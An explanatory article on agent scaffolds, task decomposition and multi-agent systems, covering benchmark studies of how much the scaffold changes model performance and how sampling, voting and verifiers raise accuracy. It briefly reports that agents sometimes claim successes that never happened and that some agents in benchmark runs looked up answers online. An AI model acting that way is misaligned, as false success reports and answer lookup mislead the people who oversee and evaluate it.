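# Agent scaffolding, task decomposition and multi-agent teams as sources of AI capability

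## What are scaffolds, task decomposition and multi-agent systems?

A scaffold is the software around a language model that supplies its prompts, gives it tools, controls what text reaches it and stops the run when the work is done. Many engineers call it a harness. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Developers can also split a large task into smaller ones, which is called task decomposition, or build a multi-agent system, in which at least one agent reads what another has written. None of this changes the model itself, but in the strongest cases that Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found, changing the scaffold achieved the same benchmark accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

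### What a single model call does

A language model takes a text and continues it. It works in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function from a finite sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the reply is complete. Developers usually pay by the token for both input and output, so token counts are the usual measure of a run's cost.

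The context window is all the text that a model can attend to in one call, including the reply it is producing. It holds a million tokens on current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts that at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. People rarely type that much, but an agent can use it all because every file it opens and every line of command output takes up room. Even when the window has space left, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot.

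A bare model only outputs text, so it "never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. To get software tests run, for example, the model writes a request in an agreed format that names a tool and the inputs for it. A separate program carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the model's next call.

A bare model also doesn't remember anything from one call to the next. Its parameters stay fixed while people use it, so the text it receives has to include whatever it needs to know about earlier work. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation again with every request. A chatbot can seem to recall the start of a conversation because it receives that text again each time. A feature in beta keeps the conversation on the server, but only until five minutes after the last request. Developers can also insert earlier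 "replies" that the model never wrote.

### The agent loop

A scaffold makes up for both limits with a loop. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a small, complete example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a source file, auth.ts.

The scaffold first sends the model the request, along with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run the test suite. The scaffold runs it and adds the output, which shows three failing tests, to the context. On the next call, the model requests the faulty code file and the test file, and the scaffold adds their contents. The model then requests an edit to auth.ts and a second test run, in which all three tests pass. Its last reply reports that the bug is fixed and contains no tool request, so the scaffold stops. If a test had still failed, the scaffold would have added the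 error message to the context and continued the loop. Developers can cap the number of rounds, but a cap of two would have ended this run before the edit.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern of reasoning, acting and observing its name. It starts from an agent that picks each action from a set A, given a context of all its earlier actions and observations. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but it stays in the context, and later steps can build on it. In the bug example, a thought might be that the tests fail only for expired sessions, so the expiry check is the likely fault.

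ReAct's first results were good but uneven. Yao and colleagues gave the model PaLM-540B no further training, only one or two worked examples for each of the two interactive tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop, and six for the question-answering test HotpotQA. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, by 10. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% that the same model reached by reasoning without search. In a sample of the HotpotQA failures, invented facts accounted for 56% when the model only reasoned and for none when it could look things up. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of ReAct's failures in the sample, and reasoning errors caused 47%, including runs in which the model kept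 repeating the same thought and action.

### The parts of a scaffold

Engineers have not agreed on which components make up a harness. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four: a loop, tools, context management, and some control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Multiple agents are optional. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes eight components, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, count twelve modules. Most versions include the following.

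- Tools are the actions open to the model, such as reading and editing files, running commands or searching the web. Small details of their design count. In the coding agent that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built, the edit command runs a syntax checker, discards any edit that breaks the file and shows the model the error.
- Prompts are the standing instructions: the agent's role, the rules of the project, sometimes a worked example. Many scaffolds add "skills", written procedures that stay out of the context until the task calls for them.
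- Context management controls what enters the window and what leaves it. SWE-agent shortens every observation older than the last five to a single line. Other scaffolds use compaction, in which the model summarises the history when the window is nearly full and carries on from the summary. Instructions from early in the run can get lost that way.
- Memory consists of notes that outlast a context window. The agent writes them to a file, and the scaffold inserts them at the start of a later session.
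- Checking is the work of a verifier, meaning anything that tests a proposed answer: a test suite, a proof checker, another model. de Macedo's reason for insisting on some independent control is that agents sometimes report a success that never happened.
- Calls to other models, or to further copies of the same one, let a scaffold get a draft reviewed, pass on part of a task or collect several answers for a vote.

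Liu argues that all these parts serve a single purpose, which is to give the model everything useful for the task at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This explains most of the list well, including why a verifier often starts with a fresh context that leaves out the reasoning behind the answer it is checking. It explains permissions less well, because most scaffolds for practical use forbid some actions or hold them until a person approves, and these rules are meant to limit what the agent can do to the world.

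The parts can also fail separately. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* points out that an agent may have all the facts about its task but stall because it lacks a procedure, or follow a sound procedure but go wrong because its information is out of date.

The term "scaffold" usually excludes changes to the model's internals. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, leaves out fine-tuning for that reason. In practice, the scaffold and the model are harder to separate. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that developers now train frontier models using particular scaffolds, so the scaffold is not a neutral wrapper. Anthropic reports that its Claude models call its own standard tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because their training included thousands of successful runs with the standard ones.

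### More thinking, more steps, more agents

Suppose the first attempt on auth.ts fails and the developer is willing to pay for a better one. The developer can spend that money in three quite different ways, which people often confuse.

The developer can run the same agent on the same task at a higher "effort" setting, which makes the model write out more reasoning before each action. The agent still has one context window and one line of thought. A related method is to run the whole attempt five times independently and keep a version that passes the tests. If the task has a short answer and no test, the scaffold can instead take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, but this is neither task decomposition nor a multi-agent system, because each attempt tackles the whole bug and none of them sees the others.

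Or the developer can split the job into steps: reproduce the failure, find the faulty line, write the fix, and run the full test suite. A single agent can work through all four in one context window, or ordinary code can set the order in advance and pass the output of each model call to the next, with a check in between. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the second arrangement prompt chaining and classes it as a "workflow". It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Splitting the job is meant to make each call easier, and may or may not use more tokens overall.

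The third option is to use more agents. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, sends one subagent to find the faulty line, a second to write the fix and a third to review it. *RocketSmith* (2026) describes how each subagent has its own context window, its own instructions and often its own selection of tools, and how a summary of its final response goes back to the agent that started it. This keeps the orchestrator's context window clear, because it never receives the thousands of lines that the first subagent searched. But the summary can omit something the next subagent needs. If it leaves out that a second file relies on the same function, the subagent that writes the fix may break that file. Teams can also be organized in many other ways, with or without an orchestrator.

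Some designs are close to the boundary between task decomposition and multi-agent systems. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on the same tasks. The first was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a plan without access to tools, and the plan was then passed to a fresh prompt to be carried out. The third had a planner, an actor and a rater that shared a record of the task, and it is the only one Starace labels multi-agent. The second design involves two contexts and a handoff, but its planner writes one document and never acts in a loop, so it is better to count it as decomposition.

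Real systems combine these elements. A team of three agents normally divides the task into parts and uses more tokens than one agent would. When such a team beats a single agent with a smaller token budget, a reader can't tell from the result alone whether the extra agents, the division of the task or the extra tokens made the difference.

### A short history

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that large models solve more problems when the examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps. In one problem, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its examples gave only the answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The paper also tested whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement, by having the model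 print a row of dots instead of the steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps, so the content of the reasoning mattered. In October 2022, ReAct added actions to the reasoning. In March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that split a user's goal into subtasks and pursued them with web browsing and file tools, without a human command at each step. According to AISafety.info, some people thought scaffolds like this would quickly lead to general AI, but they did not.

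Coding agents did better, partly because a test suite gives an agent a reliable way to check its work. In May 2024 SWE-agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The best earlier system, which retrieved likely files and wrote a fix without being able to test it, had solved 3.8%. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex followed and are now everyday products. By 2026 developers were running agents in large groups. That September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an outside force, along with about 230,000 lines of computer-checkable code. Liu attributes the proof to "a large swarm of agents".

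### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from a few standard sets of tasks.

- GAIA has 466 tasks for a general assistant, in three levels of difficulty, that call for web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps.
- SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real reported problems in open-source Python projects, using 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers judged to be clear and solvable.
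- CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from the paper's own code and data.
- BrowseComp tests whether an agent can track down facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check once found.

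## How much does the scaffold change what a model can do?

Changing the scaffold around the same model has shifted benchmark scores by as little as no measurable amount and as much as almost 50 percentage points. The largest shifts tend to occur when one of the scaffolds is a poor fit for the model or the task. Comparisons between well-built general scaffolds have found much smaller differences in accuracy, but sometimes large differences in cost.

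The elicitation gap is evaluators' term for the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with a better scaffold or more inference compute, which is computation used when running the model rather than training it. Nobody knows how well a model would perform with the best possible scaffold, so studies can only measure differences in performance between the scaffolds researchers have tried.

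### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put such improvements on a single scale. Five extra points on one benchmark may be much harder to get than five on another, so they asked how much additional training would have produced the same improvement. They called this amount the compute-equivalent gain and calculated it in four steps.

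1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 therefore means that the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, which rarely allow an exact estimate of C′, so most of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is more than 20.

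Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. Many of them, like Toolformer, change the model itself through further training, so they fall outside the usual meaning of "scaffold", even though that training typically costs less than 1% of the original. These four are closer to it, although the verifier also needs a little training:

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
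|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | More than 26 | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over alternative courses of action | HumanEval (short programming problems) | More than 10 | About 80 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | A mathematics benchmark | More than 26 | 200 |

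The gain counts only training compute and leaves out the cost of running the model. Someone who needs one difficult program can afford 80 times the price of a single model call, but could never afford to train a model with ten times the compute. A company answering millions of requests might prefer to pay for the extra training. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any individual estimate, and they warned that a gain of 10 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as ten times the training compute would, because extra training usually helps across many tasks.

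The figure for LATS compares an agent with a model given only a few examples. Most recent studies compare one agent with another, which leaves less room for improvement.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much of the current evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that runs agents on shared infrastructure and records their accuracy and cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) reported 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. They found only two of the nine benchmarks on which anyone had previously tested four or more of the leaderboard's models with the same scaffold.

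On two benchmarks, specialised scaffolds usually scored higher than a general-purpose one, the HAL Generalist Agent. CORE-Agent beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, the version of CORE-Bench in which an agent must install and run a paper's code without help. SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the largest difference between scaffolds for a single model on the small SWE-bench set was nearly 48 percentage points.

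On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation test on the leaderboard, two agents had accuracies within two points of each other, but one cost $1,577 and the other $171. The ninefold difference in cost reflects the models as well as the scaffolds, because the more expensive agent ran Claude Sonnet 4 and the other ran GPT-5.

Gundlach and colleagues analysed a later version of the data, with 18 models. They got their hundredfold saving by drawing a curve for each scaffold, showing the best accuracy at each cost, and comparing the specialised scaffolds with the generalist. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the saving would equal roughly two years of progress. But each curve pools every model that ran under that scaffold, so the cheap result and the expensive one may come from different models.

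They also used a regression to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy. The starting point was an equation that contains neither:

logit(accuracy) = constant + b × log(cost) + benchmark effect + error

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The equation had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so cost and the choice of benchmark accounted for about half of the variation. When Gundlach and colleagues refitted the equation, adding a separate term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model instead.

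This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The equation already includes cost, which carries some information about the model because stronger models often cost more per token, so the result is about accuracy at a given price. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so their terms had to fit only that benchmark's results, while each model's term had to fit results from several. One number can't accurately summarise a model that is good at coding and poor at browsing, and this gives the scaffold terms an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues add that the results depend on using HAL's generalist as the baseline and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

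The most dramatic case on the leaderboard involves Claude Opus 4.5. The HAL team first tested it on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent and got 42%. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and it scored 78%. The team confirmed the result in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Fixing errors in the grading raised the 78% to 95%, but the fair comparison is between 78% and 42%, because both come from the original grading. The leaderboard's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has these scores and costs for four Claude models:

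| Model | Claude Code | CORE-Agent | HAL Generalist Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% ($87) | 42.2% ($169) | 33.3% ($127) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.2% ($68) | 37.8% ($97) | 33.3% ($85) |
| Sonnet 4 | 46.7% ($66) | 28.9% ($50) | No result |
| Opus 4.1 | 42.2% ($332) | 51.1% ($412) | 35.6% ($375) |

Opus 4.5 was nearly twice as accurate in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent, at about half the cost. Both Sonnet models also improved, though a higher reasoning setting raises their CORE-Agent scores to 44% and 33% and narrows the difference. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, falling from the best of the four models to the worst. Each result comes from a single run on 45 tasks. The drop for Opus 4.1 was only four tasks and might disappear in a second run, but the gain for Opus 4.5 was 16 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance.

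The HAL team was unsure of the cause. The newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. If the instructions are the cause, much of the 36-point difference comes from CORE-Agent lowering the model's score, and a different plain scaffold might have done as well as Claude Code.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

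To isolate the scaffold's effect, Starace registered predictions in advance and then tested five models on 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions from GAIA. Each model attempted each question three times with each of three scaffolds: ReAct; the team of planner, actor and rater; and the planner with a separate executor. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

The table shows accuracy on the harder Level 2 questions, leaving out runs that a software fault cut short. The gap is a model's best score minus its worst.

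| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Gap in points | Gap without ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

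Starace had predicted that at least one model would show a gap of at least 10 points at Level 1, and that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Both predictions held among the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The second failed at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap of all. A statistical test confirmed that the effect of the scaffold differed between models, but stronger models were not less sensitive to it overall.

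No scaffold was best for every model. Gemini did best with the planner and executor, and this combination was also the cheapest at Level 2, at 23 cents per correct answer. But the planner and executor halved Haiku's Level 1 accuracy, from 46% under ReAct to 23%. The three-role team clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Claude models, but for Gemini and GPT-5.5 the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Contrary to Starace's expectation, planning did not help with questions that come with a document to read, though there were only 16 of these.

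ReAct also made more tool calls, averaging 22 per attempt at Level 2, compared with about 9 for the three-role team and 6 for the planner and executor. When a tool call failed partway through, agents under ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the team and 51% for the planner and executor. The experiment can't show why, but a rater might catch the error, or a written plan might still be usable afterward.

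ReAct kept its standard web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. When ReAct is left out, as in the last column of the table, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to 1 and Sonnet's from 22 to 3, while Haiku's stays at 26. Haiku, the weakest of the Claude models, is then by far the most sensitive to the scaffold, as Starace originally predicted. Gemini's 11 points don't fit a simple rule about capability, but the unequal tools may explain much of why the prediction failed.

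These results also exclude the 314 runs that the software fault ended, all of them with Claude models and none under ReAct. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap at Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Excluding them may inflate the scores of the two structured scaffolds, because the fault occurred after the software had removed earlier web results from the context. That happens in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions.

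Finally, Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, although the registered plan was to leave it on. A model that reasons at length before acting may need less help from a separate planner, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

### Comparisons that found little or no gain

Scaffolds change constantly, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the changes help. The study ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding scaffold, with the same copy of the model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

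The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend over time. One of the earliest releases had the best score. Token use, however, rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. The initial prompt and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. These two increases compound because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model on every turn.

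Some of the changes were abrupt. Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool output reached the model. The new code passed all of the project's automated tests, but none of them measured how well the agent worked or how much it cost to run.

Scaffold development may still be useful despite these results. Two runs of the same release on the same task had different outcomes about 12% of the time, so some of the variation between releases is noise. With 50 tasks, the study could also have missed a small improvement. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which may have lowered later releases' scores because they took more turns. Developers also add features for purposes other than fixing bugs, such as supporting other languages. But newer releases clearly cost more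 with this model, and they did not solve detectably more of these tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tested whether models do better with the scaffolds that leading companies build for their own models, after people suggested that METR was underestimating the models by using simple scaffolds. METR measures agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

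METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, in which one subagent advises, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. The study repeatedly resampled the results to see how much chance could have affected them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

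In case the companies' scaffolds needed more tokens, METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary estimate. The connection between METR's test system and both Claude Code and Codex was still rough, and the researcher thought small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, could bring moderate improvements. Both products also usually work with a person who checks in from time to time. METR's tasks have no such person, but GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help as if a user were there.

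Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard but made no difference to its time horizon. The tasks differ, but so do the scaffolds Claude Code was compared with. METR's ReAct loop leaves the model largely free to work in its own way, while CORE-Agent has specific instructions for CORE-Bench. The two results are compatible if Opus 4.5 works well in any scaffold that gives it adequate tools and doesn't interfere.

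A larger recent test, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Three open-weight models each attempted 642 coding tasks under three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing. The choice of scaffold mainly affected token use, and only for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million under all three. How an agent worked mattered under every scaffold. With run length held constant, testing the code after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success.

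### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score measures a model and a scaffold together, under a particular budget. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that people nevertheless read it as a fact about the model, a sign of progress in the field, or a forecast of how a product will perform. Its main example is SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Papers often present differences of two to four points between models as meaningful advances, and an undisclosed change of scaffold could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

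The model still matters a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results on fixing software bugs. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the worst scaffold in the collection to the best raised its score from 33.6% to 53.6%. These results come from different teams, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that a poor choice of scaffold can lower the score almost as much as using an older model.

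Model rankings are more stable across scaffolds on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were under different scaffolds. It estimated 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, where the rankings largely agreed, and 0.151 for Online Mind2Web, where they hardly agreed. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577. The high figure for CORE-Bench Hard is compatible with the reshuffled Claude models, because a ranking that spans very weak and very strong models can stay mostly intact while a few close competitors change places. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found only a 58% chance that two models would keep their order when the scaffold changed.

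Small tests can exaggerate the scaffold's effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points on τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. That experiment used 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the difference was four tasks.

If the agent solved the tasks honestly and the grading was sound, it is reasonable to treat a score as a minimum, since a better scaffold could only reveal more ability. But some scaffolds make a model look more capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one τ-bench scaffold because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself, and they found other agents looking up the answers online.

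Gundlach and colleagues recommend that anyone choosing a product test the model in the scaffold they will use. To estimate the most a model can do, they recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result. Trying several scaffolds narrows the elicitation gap but doesn't close it, because someone may later build a scaffold that works better than any of those tested.

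## How do better reasoning procedures raise performance?

A model that fails a problem on the first attempt can often solve it with more room to reason, more attempts or a chance to revise. Procedures that build on this use more inference compute on a task without splitting it into subtasks. With enough attempts, the model usually produces a right answer at least once. Recognising that answer is harder, and the scaffold's ability to do so limits how much most of these procedures improve performance.

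### Longer reasoning

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do more computation before answering if it writes out its reasoning first. Each intermediate result enters the context window, where the model can use it to produce later tokens. Chain-of-thought prompting used worked examples to elicit this reasoning, but developers now train models to write long chains of reasoning without them.

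More reasoning does not always help. According to *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), earlier work on reasoning models found that accuracy falls as the reasoning grows beyond some length. The paper's own experiments showed the same pattern when small models revised their answers.

Long reasoning is also slow, because the model generates tokens one after another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Extending one line of reasoning took fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy than voting over several separate attempts. But the attempts can run at the same time, so voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

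### Repeated sampling

Because software draws each token from a probability distribution, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

P(at least one right answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts (k = 100) is right is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Fourteen attempts are enough to raise the chance above 50%.

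Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Putting the model's average accuracy p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k can overstate coverage. If a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average accuracy is 5%. The formula then predicts coverage of over 99% after 100 attempts, but actual coverage is about 50%, because more attempts don't help with the second half. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula overstates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty in this way.

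*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that repeated sampling can greatly increase the share of tasks a model solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system had solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

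Coverage in these experiments often followed the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model and task. When a and b are both negative, coverage climbs towards 100% ever more slowly as attempts increase. The Pythia models were an exception on CodeContests, where they solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

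The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is the share of tasks for which at least one of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A developer with a new bug may not have tests that good, and would then have to find a working fix among the candidates.

Newer models may also have less to gain from repeated sampling. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which training on reasoning raises accuracy on the first attempt but lowers coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. The training makes certain lines of reasoning more probable, so the model produces the usual solution more often but can have a harder time reaching an unusual one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results for several numbers of attempts, from 1 to 256.

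### Voting

Self-consistency, the vote over several attempts, works when correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, a vote over 100 attempts will nearly always be right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that, in the method's original tests, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

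If one particular wrong answer comes up 30% of the time in the earlier problem with p = 0.05, a hundred attempts will produce about 5 copies of the right answer and 30 of that wrong one. The right answer will almost certainly appear, but it has less than one chance in 10,000 of winning the vote. Voting therefore does worse than a single attempt, which would be right 5% of the time, and adding more attempts makes the wrong answer even more likely to win.

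Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for the Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the Llama model. It lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama, but large gains on a few questions more than made up for these losses.

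As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick found that accuracy reaches this level within a few dozen attempts. This explains a result that Brown and colleagues had reported but not explained. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on competition mathematics problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% under the selection method that improved most.

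Voting over a few attempts is still often worth the extra compute. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed results from 14 pairings of model and benchmark and found that voting over five attempts raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 74.7%, more than a debate among five agents did.

### Correlated errors

Voting over several different models helps less when they share the same weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this kind of voting with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% that the best model scored alone. The models clearly shared many misconceptions. When they got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some of that agreement is inevitable when there are only a few options. The equal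 vote also gave the weakest model as much weight as the strongest.

Correlation also reduces what a benchmark run can tell a researcher about a model. Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent attempts that n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts estimate accuracy about as precisely as 9 independent ones, and no number of attempts can match more than 1/ρ, or 10, independent ones. Most of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems, so a researcher who wants a more precise estimate should add problems instead of attempts. The formula applies to the accuracy estimate, not to coverage or the outcome of a vote.

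### Choosing with a verifier

A verifier can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. In best-of-k selection, the model writes k answers y₁ to y_k to a problem x, the verifier V gives each one a score, and the scaffold returns the answer with the highest score:

y* = argmax V(x, yᵢ)

With a perfect verifier, accuracy equals coverage. Proof checkers come close to this for formal mathematics, and good test suites do for some software.

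Small error rates in the verifier matter a great deal when right answers are rare. With p = 0.05 and k = 100 again, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones will accept about 5 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Drawing 1,000 attempts leaves that ratio unchanged. Reducing the false-accept rate to 1% raises the share of accepted answers that are right to 84%.

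*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found this kind of limit in practice. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a set of hard geometry problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the answers chosen with a trained verifier stayed at about 38%.

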